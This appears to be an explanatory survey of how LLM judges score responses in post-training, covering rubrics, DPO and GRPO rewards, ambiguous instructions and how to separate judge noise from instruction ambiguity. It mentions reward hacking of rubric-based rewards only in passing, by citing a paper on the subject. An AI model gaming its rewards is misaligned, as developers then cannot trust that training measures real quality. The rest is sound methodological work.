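# Judge Disagreement and Reward Variance as Signals of Ambiguous Instructions

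## Judges, rewards and unclear instructions

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use examples and scores to train it to follow instructions well, a stage called post-training. When the task is a sum or a computer program, an automatic check can supply the score. Nobody can write such a check for a condolence letter or a summary, so developers often have a second language model, called the judge, grade the response. Two judges may score the same response differently, and one judge may give it a 3 and later a 4. This variation might mean that the instruction was unclear, but it might equally mean that the judging was poor. The remedies differ, since rewriting an instruction won't improve a bad judge.

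### From a score to an update

Both sorts of scoring appear in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models. For mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with the known answer and returns 1 or 0. For open-ended chat, a judge (usually the model Qwen3 32B) scores the response between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. The score is the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely.

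Under one prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge gives a response a single whole number from 0 to 9. The judge must put faithful execution of the user's instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and must check that the response contains neither more nor less than the instruction requires. A judge can hardly apply that last rule without first deciding what the user wanted.

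Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply to the response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A label such as "Essential" or "Optional" set each criterion's weight. They tried two ways of getting a reward. In one, the judge gives a yes or no on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria are weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, a response that meets only the first two earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. In the other, the judge considers the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1. Rubrics can also list faults to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a response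 gains credit for each listed fault that the judge does not find in it.

The rubrics seem to help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models that Gunjal and colleagues trained on whole-rubric scores did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than models trained on a plain 1–10 score. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The 7% figure is perhaps more reliable, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, describe the method as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

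Judges' scores enter training by two main routes. One is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same instruction and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The judge compares the responses before training starts, and only their order is kept. The DPO data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 included 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The developers built another 125,000 pairs without a judge. They took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, relying on the difference in ability. When a judge does choose, an instruction with two readings is a problem because a change of reading can swap the chosen and rejected labels, which trains the model toward the opposite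 preference.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a model on responses it generates during training. For each instruction, the model produces a group of responses, called rollouts, often 8 or 16. The judge scores each rollout, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If four rollouts earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and the other two don't contribute to it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a typical setup with eight rollouts per prompt and a judge that receives the user's message, the response and a rubric. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the score to a reward between 0 and 1.

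On that scale, an error of one point changes a reward by 0.25. Suppose all eight rollouts deserve a 4 but the judge gives one of them a 5. That rollout's reward is then about 0.22 above the group's average and the other seven are about 0.03 below it, so the model learns to prefer one response over seven equally good ones. People are unlikely to catch such errors by hand. Rezaei and colleagues count about a million calls to the judge for five passes through 12,519 medical prompts with 16 rollouts each. A second judge would double that number, which is one reason most training runs use only one.

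### Three kinds of unclear instruction

An ambiguous instruction has two or more reasonable readings that would rank responses differently. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is a transformer?" An explanation of coils and voltages is a good answer if the user means the electrical device, but useless if they mean the neural network behind modern language models.

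An underspecified instruction omits information needed to decide what a good response is. "What book should I read next?", also from Malaviya and colleagues, has only one meaning, but the best answer depends on the reader's tastes. Long instructions can also be underspecified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) deals with developers' prompts for commercial applications, some of which run to thousands of words and still omit requirements that matter to users. Its examples include a travel adviser that suggested activities without mentioning their prerequisites.

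Low-quality instructions include ambiguous and underspecified ones, as well as those that are contradictory, unanswerable, garbled or trivial. For example, "Reply in one word and explain your reasons in full" is clear but contradictory, so no response can satisfy it.

Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models and had GPT-4o label them, allowing more than one label per query. It labelled 1.87% as ambiguous, 18.27% as lacking essential information, 18.69% as dependent on opinion or personal values, and 76.17% as open-ended, with many possible detailed answers. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, a little over half, needed further context. The true share of ambiguous queries could well be higher, because the labels came from models and the category was narrow (a word with two senses is the typical case). Still, if strict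 ambiguity is anywhere near this rare, a filter that selects instructions with widely spread scores will mostly select instructions that aren't ambiguous in this sense.

An ambiguous word can have several meanings, or one meaning with an unclear boundary. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity" for both. Their example of the first is "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Their example of the second, vagueness, is "tall", which names a single property but doesn't specify the height at which it begins. The two might produce different patterns of scores, since one would expect a word with two meanings to divide judges into groups and a vague word to scatter their scores along the scale.

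### Clear instructions with unclear rubrics, and the reverse

A judge works from an instruction and a rubric, and a flaw in either can cause disagreement. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe a task that asks for the correct totals of 30 invoices. The task is clear, but the rubric awards ten points for correct totals without supplying an answer key. Every judge therefore has to redo the arithmetic, and judges that make different mistakes will give different scores. In another of their examples, the task is to summarise a study, and the rubric gives all ten points to a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed", so each judge has to decide how much detail is sufficient. In both cases the scores may vary widely, and rewriting the instruction would not reduce the variation.

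Judges can also agree when the instruction is unclear, which is harder to notice. This can happen when a rubric assumes an audience, a jurisdiction or some other context that the prompt never gave, a fault that Aich and colleagues catalogue. Malaviya and colleagues use the question "Is coffee good for you?" as an example of missing context. If a rubric gave full marks to any answer with a warning about high blood pressure, judges could apply it easily and would probably agree. The question would still be underspecified, because nobody knows whether the user has high blood pressure, and the judges' agreement would come from a guess by whoever wrote the rubric. Rubrics written from a single reference answer, as in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, seem especially prone to this, since the reference answer already reflects one reading.

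### Three spreads

Papers on this subject use words such as "variance" and "disagreement" for at least three different quantities. The instruction "Make this report shorter for the board" is enough to show how they differ. The user could reasonably want either the same report in fewer words or a new document for directors that puts the decision and the cost at the top and leaves out the technical detail. The instruction also doesn't say how long the result should be. Suppose that a model in training writes eight versions, that version B is a one-page brief containing little except the decision and the cost, and that judges score on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores below are invented.

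| Spread | What stays fixed | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun variance | Instruction, rubric, response, judge | The judge's random sampling | One judge scores version B five times: 4, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
| Between-judge disagreement | Instruction, rubric, response | The judge | Three judges score version B once each: 5, 2, 4 |
| Response variance | Instruction, rubric, judge | The response | One judge scores all eight versions: 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 |

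Rerun variance exists because a language model chooses each word at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model takes the most likely word. The judge in *From Preference Data to Personalization* ran at zero, so rerunning it would barely change its scores. This hides the judge's uncertainty, because a judge that gives 55% probability to a 5 and 45% to a 2 will print a 5 every time. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) instead read the probabilities directly, which shows in one call roughly what many reruns at a higher temperature would show.

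Measuring between-judge disagreement requires a panel of several different judges that score the same response. Liu and colleagues measure it as the gap between the highest and lowest score, divided by the length of the scale. Version B's scores of 5, 2 and 4 have a gap of 3 on a scale of length 4, which gives a disagreement of 0.75. The directors' reading of the instruction may explain the 5, and the shorter-report reading may explain the 2. But the judge that gave the 2 may also be weak, or might have given a 4 if run again. When each judge scores only once, the disagreement includes rerun variance, and separating the two requires repeated scores and some statistical theory.

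Judges differ a good deal even when the prompts and rubrics stay the same. Liu and colleagues trained one small model separately under each of five judges. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, against 0.257 before training. The 0.043 gap between the best and worst of these models is slightly larger than the worst one's gain from training. One of the five judges also graded that test, which may have skewed the comparison, but scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, also ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. These differences could come from the judges' mistakes and biases or from different readings of the same rubric.

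Response variance is different, and in GRPO it is useful. If all eight versions of the board report earned the same reward, none would score above the average and the model would have nothing to learn from them. Olmo 3 removes such groups from training for this reason. Much of the literature calls response variance "reward variance", but that name fits the other two spreads equally well. A developer who reads that high reward variance is good for training could therefore conclude that disagreement among judges about version B is good too, when it is harmful.

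Low response variance does not show that an instruction is clear, either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a test on short programming problems with details missing from the descriptions. Inconsistency among the models' programs was 2.79 times as high as with complete descriptions. Yet on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified problems, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten sampled programs behaved alike because they followed the same interpretation. The test measured programs, not rewards, but programs that behave alike will pass or fail the same tests. Similarly, a model that always interprets "shorter for the board" as fewer words may produce eight similar reports with similar scores.

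### What the spread is for

This raises two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether the spread of scores reflects ambiguity in the instruction or judge noise, meaning spread that comes from the judge's randomness, bias or lack of competence. The second is whether acting on the spread improves training. A developer can exclude an instruction or response whose uncertainty passes a threshold (gating), keep the example but reduce its influence on the update (down-weighting), or rewrite the instruction or the rubric.

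Whether disagreement identifies ambiguous instructions and whether gating on it improves training are separate questions. If disagreement is nearly all judge noise, rewriting instructions would be wasted effort, but gating could still help because a reward that the judges cannot agree on may be of little use whatever the cause. Gating might do harm even if disagreement identifies ambiguous instructions very well, because people will keep making ambiguous requests after training ends. A model that never sees "Make this report shorter for the board" in training gets no practice in asking how long the report should be.

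## What theory says the spread of scores can reveal

If three judges each score version B of the board report three times, the nine scores can contain both rerun variance and between-judge disagreement. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the two exactly:

total variance = mean rerun variance + variance of the judges' mean scores

Each judge's scores have a variance around that judge's own average, and the mean rerun variance is the average of these three variances. The remaining term, the between-judge variance, is the variance of the three judges' averages. When every judge has the same number of runs, the two terms add up to the variance of all nine scores. The law holds regardless of why the scores vary, so we can't identify the cause from it alone.

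### Three panels

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Case | Cause of the spread | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean rerun variance | Between-judge variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ambiguous instruction | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.56 |
| B | Clear task that is hard to grade | 5, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 1 | 2.67 | 0 |
| C | Judges' different tastes in length | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.56 |

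In case A, the instruction is "Make this report shorter for the board" and the response is the one-page brief. Judges 1 and 3 read the instruction as asking for a new document for directors. Judge 2 reads it as asking for the same report in fewer words, so it scores the brief lower. The judges' average scores are 4, 2 and 5, with a mean of 3.67. Their squared distances from that mean are 0.11, 2.78 and 1.78, which average 1.56. Each judge gives the same score on every rerun, so the rerun variance is 0.

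Case B is the invoice task without an answer key, and the judges make different mistakes on each run. Each judge's scores have a variance of 2.67, but all three judges average 3, so the between-judge variance is 0.

In case C, the instruction clearly asks for a one-page brief for the directors with the decision and the cost. All three judges interpret it the same way, but Judge 2 marks short responses down whatever the instruction, and Judge 3 marks them up. The scores are the same as in case A.

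Without reruns, case B would have had only one score from each judge: 5, 1 and 3. The variance of these scores is 2.67, larger than the between-judge variance in case A, and all of it would have looked like disagreement between judges. Each rerun must also produce a new reply. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the rerun variance look like zero.

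Three runs per judge is still very few. The judges in case B average exactly 3 only because the example is contrived. If real judges had the same rerun variance and the same long-run average, their three-run averages would still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.89 (2.67 divided by 3). An estimate of between-judge disagreement has to allow for this chance variation.

### Verdicts instead of scores

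Some judges give a verdict, such as "the first response is better", instead of a number. Verdicts have no average, so the counterpart of variance is entropy. If p is the share of verdicts in each category, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the categories. Entropy is 0 bits when all the verdicts are the same and 1 bit when two verdicts are equally common. It splits in the same way as variance:

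entropy of the pooled verdicts = mean entropy of each judge's verdicts + disagreement between the judges

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the verdict and the judge who gave it. Suppose one judge always chooses the first response and another always chooses the second. The pooled entropy is 1 bit and each judge's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both judges instead choose at random, the pooled entropy is still 1 bit, but each judge's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0.

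Entropy ignores the distance between grades. Scores of 4, 2 and 5 have the same entropy as scores of 4, 3 and 5 (1.58 bits), although their variances are 1.56 and 0.67. Variance accounts for distance but assumes that grades are equally spaced, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) calls debatable. The step from 1 to 2 on a rubric might separate a dangerous answer from a poor one, while the step from 4 to 5 separates two good ones.

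### Uncertainty in the item and in the judge

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the item and can't be removed by learning more, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) applies this distinction to LLM judges. Aleatoric uncertainty is disagreement among the experts the judge stands in for, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the judge's prediction of how those experts' scores would split. If a judge predicts that a third of experts would give the brief a 2, and a third of them would, its prediction is correct even though the experts disagree.

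The usual method in machine learning matches these two kinds of uncertainty to the two terms of the variance formula. Researchers train several copies of a model, treat disagreement between the copies as epistemic, and treat the average of each copy's own uncertainty as aleatoric. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that every copy is learning the same true distribution of answers. Copies that had learned it fully would therefore agree, and any uncertainty left in each copy would come from the item.

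This method gets both panels above wrong, because the instruction in case A causes spread between the judges, while the judges in case B cause spread in the reruns. It fails on case A because it relies on a competent judge spreading its own scores over the possible readings, which language models often don't do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term. If different judges settle on different readings, the ambiguity becomes steady disagreement between them.

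Hou and colleagues' own method reverses the labels. They keep the model fixed and vary the text by adding clarifications to a question, such as naming a country for "Who is the president of this country?" Disagreement between answers under different clarifications counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty that remains under each clarification is closer to epistemic. The entropy formula is the same, so the meaning of its terms depends on what the experimenter varied.

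The boundary also depends on how much information is available. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two categories that overlap on one measurement but separate when a second is added. Likewise, no judge could tell from "Make this report shorter for the board" which document the user wants, but the user could explain in a sentence.

### Why scores cannot separate ambiguity from bias

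A simple model shows why cases A and C are indistinguishable. A judge's long-run average score is the quality of the response under that judge's reading of the instruction, plus the judge's bias. Three judges give three averages, but the model has six unknowns, a quality and a bias for each judge. More reruns make the averages more precise but don't separate quality from bias. A fourth judge adds one average and two more unknowns. Any statistic calculated from the scores, whether variance, entropy or range, must therefore be the same for A and C.

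This limits what one can conclude from stable disagreement. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between judges was roughly two to four times that within judges. *MÖVE* reasonably concludes that the judges differ systematically, but this is true of the judges in both A and C, so the finding does not distinguish A from C.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) proves a more general result about models that answer questions. It defines a model's epistemic uncertainty as the gap between its predicted probabilities and the true distribution of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any prediction over K possible answers, the true distribution may match the prediction, which makes the gap 0. It may also put all its probability on the answer the model gave the lowest probability. That lowest probability is at most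 1/K, so the gap is then at least log K. The prediction is the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from it alone can distinguish them.

Their result for groups of models applies even more directly to a panel of judges. Suppose three judges are each certain of a different verdict, so that they disagree as much as possible. If people also divide equally among the three verdicts, the panel's average matches the division exactly and its error is 0. If everybody favours the same verdict, the error is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even though the judges behave identically.

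However, Tomov and colleagues also prove that a wide spread guarantees error when only one answer is correct, because any probability given to other answers goes to wrong ones. This guarantee doesn't cover open-ended tasks. But if the developer already knows that the invoice task is clear, disagreement over the invoices is good evidence of bad judging.

### Agreement on an ambiguous instruction

Even when the rubric contains no assumptions, judges can agree on an ambiguous instruction because they interpret it the same way. If all three judges take the board instruction as a request for a directors' brief and give version B a 4 every time, both variances are 0, even though a user who wanted the same report in fewer words would find the brief useless. Between-judge variance measures only differences between judges, so an assumption that shifts all their scores together does not affect it.

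Shared assumptions seem likely, since many models learn from similar text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include "monoculture", where different models resolve an ambiguous expression in the same way, among the risks of ambiguity collapse. There is more direct evidence that judges share mistakes. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

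effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel of nine judges, it gives 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when they voted unanimously. Both figures come from items with reference answers, so they measure shared errors rather than shared readings of ambiguous instructions. But models that make the same errors may well also make the same assumptions about what an ambiguous instruction means.

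Agreement can also depend on which response the judges see. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) proves that if every reading of a question leads to the same distribution of answers, a measure of ambiguity based on the answers is 0, however many readings there are. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" can mean the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, but both may lead to the same building. The proof is about answers, but the same algebra applies to scores. A version of the board report that kept all the content in half the words and opened with the decision might earn a 4 under either reading. Judges who scored only this version would then agree, even if they would disagree sharply about the other seven.

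Nahum and colleagues also prove the converse, that a question with one reading can look ambiguous when two clarifications with the same meaning but different wording lead a model to different answers. A panel has the same weakness if its judges respond differently to the wording of a clear instruction.

### Information from outside the panel

The scores are the same in cases A and C, so telling the cases apart requires more information. One option is to measure each judge's bias on other instructions that are known to be clear. Suppose that on those instructions, Judge 2 scores short responses two points lower than Judge 1 does, and Judge 3 scores them one point higher. Correcting the scores of 4, 2 and 5 for these differences makes them all 4, so the disagreement in case C disappears. In case A, the judges would show no such differences on clear instructions, so the disagreement would remain.

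Real biases are harder to remove than a constant offset. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares judges' essay scores with human ones on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 points below it. Rank correlations don't reveal such differences, because subtracting the same number of points from every essay leaves the order unchanged. But the judges' severity also varied with the quality of the essay, so subtracting one number per judge would not fully correct the scores. The model of scores in *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives each judge a constant bias, so it would miss length bias, which varies with the response.

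A judge that takes one point off every response does little harm in GRPO, because the group's average also falls by a point, but a judge that takes a point off only short responses changes which responses the model learns to produce. Some of the disagreement that a panel measures is therefore harmless, and a developer who filters on raw disagreement would discard some data unnecessarily.

Human labels can help show why judges disagree. If people who score the one-page brief divide in the same way as the judges, the cause is probably in the item, and if they agree with one another, it is probably in the judges. Lail divides the variance of the next human score into each person's inconsistency, disagreement among people, and uncertainty about the average opinion. Collecting more labels reduces only the last of these. Lail counts a judge's prediction as some number of human labels, then adds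 real labels to it, a method he checks on dice with known odds. As with judges, one label from each person isn't enough to tell inconsistency from disagreement. People also have different tastes in length, so disagreement among them needn't mean that the instruction is ambiguous.

Editing the instruction seems the most direct test, because it changes only the suspected cause. The developer keeps the judges, the rubric and the response fixed and adds a sentence to the instruction, such as "The directors need a new document, not a cut version of this one." In case A, Judge 2's score should rise towards the others. In case C, it should stay at 2, since Judge 2 had already interpreted the instruction correctly. The opposite edit, asking for the same report in fewer words, should lower the scores of Judges 1 and 3 in case A.

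The edit should settle the disputed reading without mentioning the feature that the judges are suspected of favouring. A sentence that stressed how short the document should be might raise Judge 2's score in case C as well, by making it less likely to penalise a short response, and bias would then be mistaken for ambiguity.

### One response for several people

In the cases so far, unclear instructions make judges disagree with each other, while a single judge's scores vary between reruns only because of noise. Requests on behalf of a group can break this pattern, because a single judge may fill the same gap in the instruction differently each time it scores. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in travel plans for groups. One request is for a weekend trip for three people: a photographer who likes quiet places, someone with limited mobility,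 and someone with little time who wants to see the popular sights.

They define the ideal score as a weighted average of how satisfied each person would be with the plan. A judge that gives one overall score has to estimate each person's satisfaction and also decide how much each person counts, usually without stating the weights. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the variance of the score has three main terms:

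variance of the score = error in estimating satisfaction + drift in the weights + residual noise

There is also a cross term, for occasions when a satisfaction estimate and its weight are both off.

Weight drift matters more when the plan suits some people much better than others. Take two travellers, with satisfactions of 9 and 1 out of 10. Equal weights give a score of 5.0, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 5.8. If both satisfactions were 5, the score would be 5.0 under any weights, since whatever weight one traveller gains the other loses. When the drift is similar for everybody, its contribution to the variance is

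n² / (n − 1) × variance of each weight × variance of the satisfactions

where n is the number of people. Doubling the differences in satisfaction therefore quadruples the contribution. In a real case with five travellers, whose estimated satisfactions were 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6, the judge put more weight than usual on the two least satisfied, and this alone lowered the plan's score by 0.69 on a scale from 1 to 10.

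Zheng and colleagues measured the drift with the model Gemini-3-Flash at a temperature of zero. Exact reruns always gave the same score, so the team reworded and rearranged each plan without changing its content. With eight travellers, weight drift moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation of its scores, and by 38% at the 95th percentile, but it explained only about 2% to 7% of the total variance across group sizes. When the team recalculated the scores with equal weights, the variance for eight travellers fell from 0.96 to 0.72, but most of that fall probably occurred because equal weights also average out errors in the satisfaction estimates better. Drift appears to be a small part of the noise on average, though it could still reverse the order of two plans with similar scores.

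Weight drift is a form of underspecification because the request doesn't establish whose needs come first. Every word in "Plan a weekend for the three of us" is clear, but even a skilled judge couldn't find the right weights in the plan itself. The judge has to choose them, and small things can influence its choice. For the three travellers above, changing only the order in which the plan discussed them raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. This variation is partly judge noise, as a developer would probably assume, but ranking the travellers' needs in the request would remove one of its causes.

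Averaging many scores reduces the drift, but the result still reflects the judge's average weights, which may differ from the ones the user would choose. A rubric may not help either, because a criterion such as "satisfies the travellers' constraints" still leaves the judge to decide whose constraints matter most. Zheng and colleagues instead fix the weights before scoring any plan, giving more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet, and then have the judge assess each person's satisfaction separately. This stops the drift, but the weights are still a guess about what the group wants.

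## Repeated-judging studies: how much of the spread is noise

To measure judge noise, researchers keep the instruction and the response fixed and vary only the judging. They run the same judge again, swap the order of two responses, reword the judge's prompt, translate the text or use a different judge. The measured noise ranges from almost none to a great deal, partly because the studies use different judges and tasks and partly because some measures of agreement are misleading.

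### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges, or two runs of one judge, give the same verdict. It can be high even when the verdicts are random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two judges who label items at random, each applying one label 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. They would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

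Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. In the example it is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If the two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, starting from disagreement:

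alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges and with missing scores, and it can weight a three-point gap between scores more heavily than a one-point gap. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 is good and anything below 0.667 is doubtful. For numerical scores, many researchers instead report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items.

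All these statistics depend on the items as well as the judge. If a judge's scores vary by half a point between repeated runs, alpha will be high for a mixture of terrible and excellent responses, and low for responses that are all fairly good. GRPO compares rollouts from one model on one instruction, so a judge that looks reliable on a varied test set may be much less reliable in training.

### The same judge, run again

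Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On one task, labeling a news summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. That task has a clear question with a factual answer, so most of the variation is probably noise. On another task, choosing the better of two conversations or calling a tie, the alphas fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of the 761 examples.

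Repeated verdicts were much more stable in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) than in *Rating Roulette*. GPT-5.5 judged three times whether a medical or scientific response met a single rubric criterion. Any two verdicts agreed 94.6% to 95.2% of the time, depending on the dataset, and kappa was 0.86 to 0.88. The gap could be due to GPT-5.5 being a much newer model than the judges in *Rating Roulette*, or to a single criterion being a narrower question than which conversation is better.

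The rewards are less stable than the 95% agreement on each criterion suggests. In the groups of rollouts that Yazdani and colleagues examined, 52% to 81% of the criteria received the same verdict for every rollout. These criteria add the same amount to each reward, so the ranking depends on the others, on which the judge is least consistent. For criteria met by between 10% and 90% of rollouts, agreement between repeated verdicts fell to between 86.0% and 90.5%. When the team used the repeated verdicts to recalculate the rewards that GRPO uses, pairs of rollouts with different rewards kept their order only 70.6% of the time on average.

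Other studies find little rerun variance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored models' answers for signs of misalignment three times at a temperature of zero. It gave identical scores for 94% of answers, with an ICC of 0.977. For *MÖVE*, GPT-4o mini judged 200 items per task ten times each, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

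The consistency of a judge's scores also depends on the criterion. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses judges to evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Across repeated runs, alpha was 0.93 for the agent's efficiency and 0.91 for its choice of tools, but lower for the quality of its plan and the logical consistency of its reasoning. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests on summaries, fluency had the least stable scores. Fluency might be hard for a judge to assess, but alpha would also be low if nearly all the summaries were fluent.

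Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation but doesn't make the judge more accurate. On the summary-labelling task, Qwen3's accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was 79.4% for one run with sampling, 79.2% at temperature zero and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern.

### How many reruns are enough

A few reruns are enough for a much more reliable average. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. These figures fit a standard formula for the reliability of an average of k runs:

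reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one run. With only 20 solutions, though, the single-run figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87.

Estimating the variance for one response takes many more runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance estimate from n runs is √(2 / (n − 1)) times the true variance. Yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem, because a judge whose verdict varies between runs can easily give the same verdict every time in a small sample. The last column below assumes that each run has a one-in-five chance of giving the less common verdict.

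| Runs per response | Standard error of the variance estimate | Chance that all verdicts match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 33% |
| 10 | 47% | 11% |
| 20 | 32% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.1% |

With three runs, the standard error of the variance estimate is as large as the variance. Three runs can still measure the average noise over a large dataset, since the errors for individual responses largely cancel. This is probably why Haldar and Hockenmaier found no significant change in alpha when they tried up to ten runs. But a developer who discards individual instructions based on three runs will often discard the wrong ones.

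In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many responses. They collected 30 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt–response pairs from two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, and simulated reruns by drawing from these ratings. Their method first rates every pair about 20 times to estimate the variance of its ratings. Each later call goes to the pair with the highest ratio of estimated variance to number of ratings so far, so a pair with four times the variance of another ends up with roughly four times as many ratings.

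The measure of success was the largest error in any pair's average score. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 with equal allocation and 0.265 with the adaptive method. Equal allocation still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 calls. Saha and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation, but with half the calls it matched or beat equal allocation in only four of the eight judge-attribute combinations they report. When they cut the first stage to about 11 ratings per pair, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. Around 20 runs therefore seems a sensible minimum for deciding which responses are noisy.

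A guarantee requires far more. Saha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the relative error in every pair's variance estimate stays below

2 × √(log(4KB / δ) / n)

where K is the number of pairs, B is the total number of calls, δ sets the permitted chance of failure and n is the number of ratings for the pair. With their 1,000 pairs, 50,000 calls and δ of 0.007, a guaranteed error below 50% would take about 385 ratings per pair. The bound is cautious because it covers all the pairs throughout the process. Even 20 runs would be expensive in training, since the medical run that Rezaei and colleagues costed at a million judge calls would need 20 million.

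The method finds pairs with high variance to average the noise away, not to filter for ambiguous instructions. It would work equally well whether the noise came from a vague question or a weak judge.

### Order, wording and language

Rerunning a judge misses some noise. A judge that always prefers whichever response comes first will give the same verdict every time, so its bias shows only when the responses are swapped. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses in both orders on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The team excluded two judges from its main analysis of attributes because their position bias was so severe. For the other 19, it counted an attribute comparison only if the judge chose the same response in both orders.

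Small changes to the judge's prompt can also matter. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with the original prompt and with versions that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They used a statistical model to estimate the underlying quality of each response and measured how much this quality varied among responses with the same score. They call a judge consistent if this variation changes by less than 10% across prompt versions. They also require at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences between responses.

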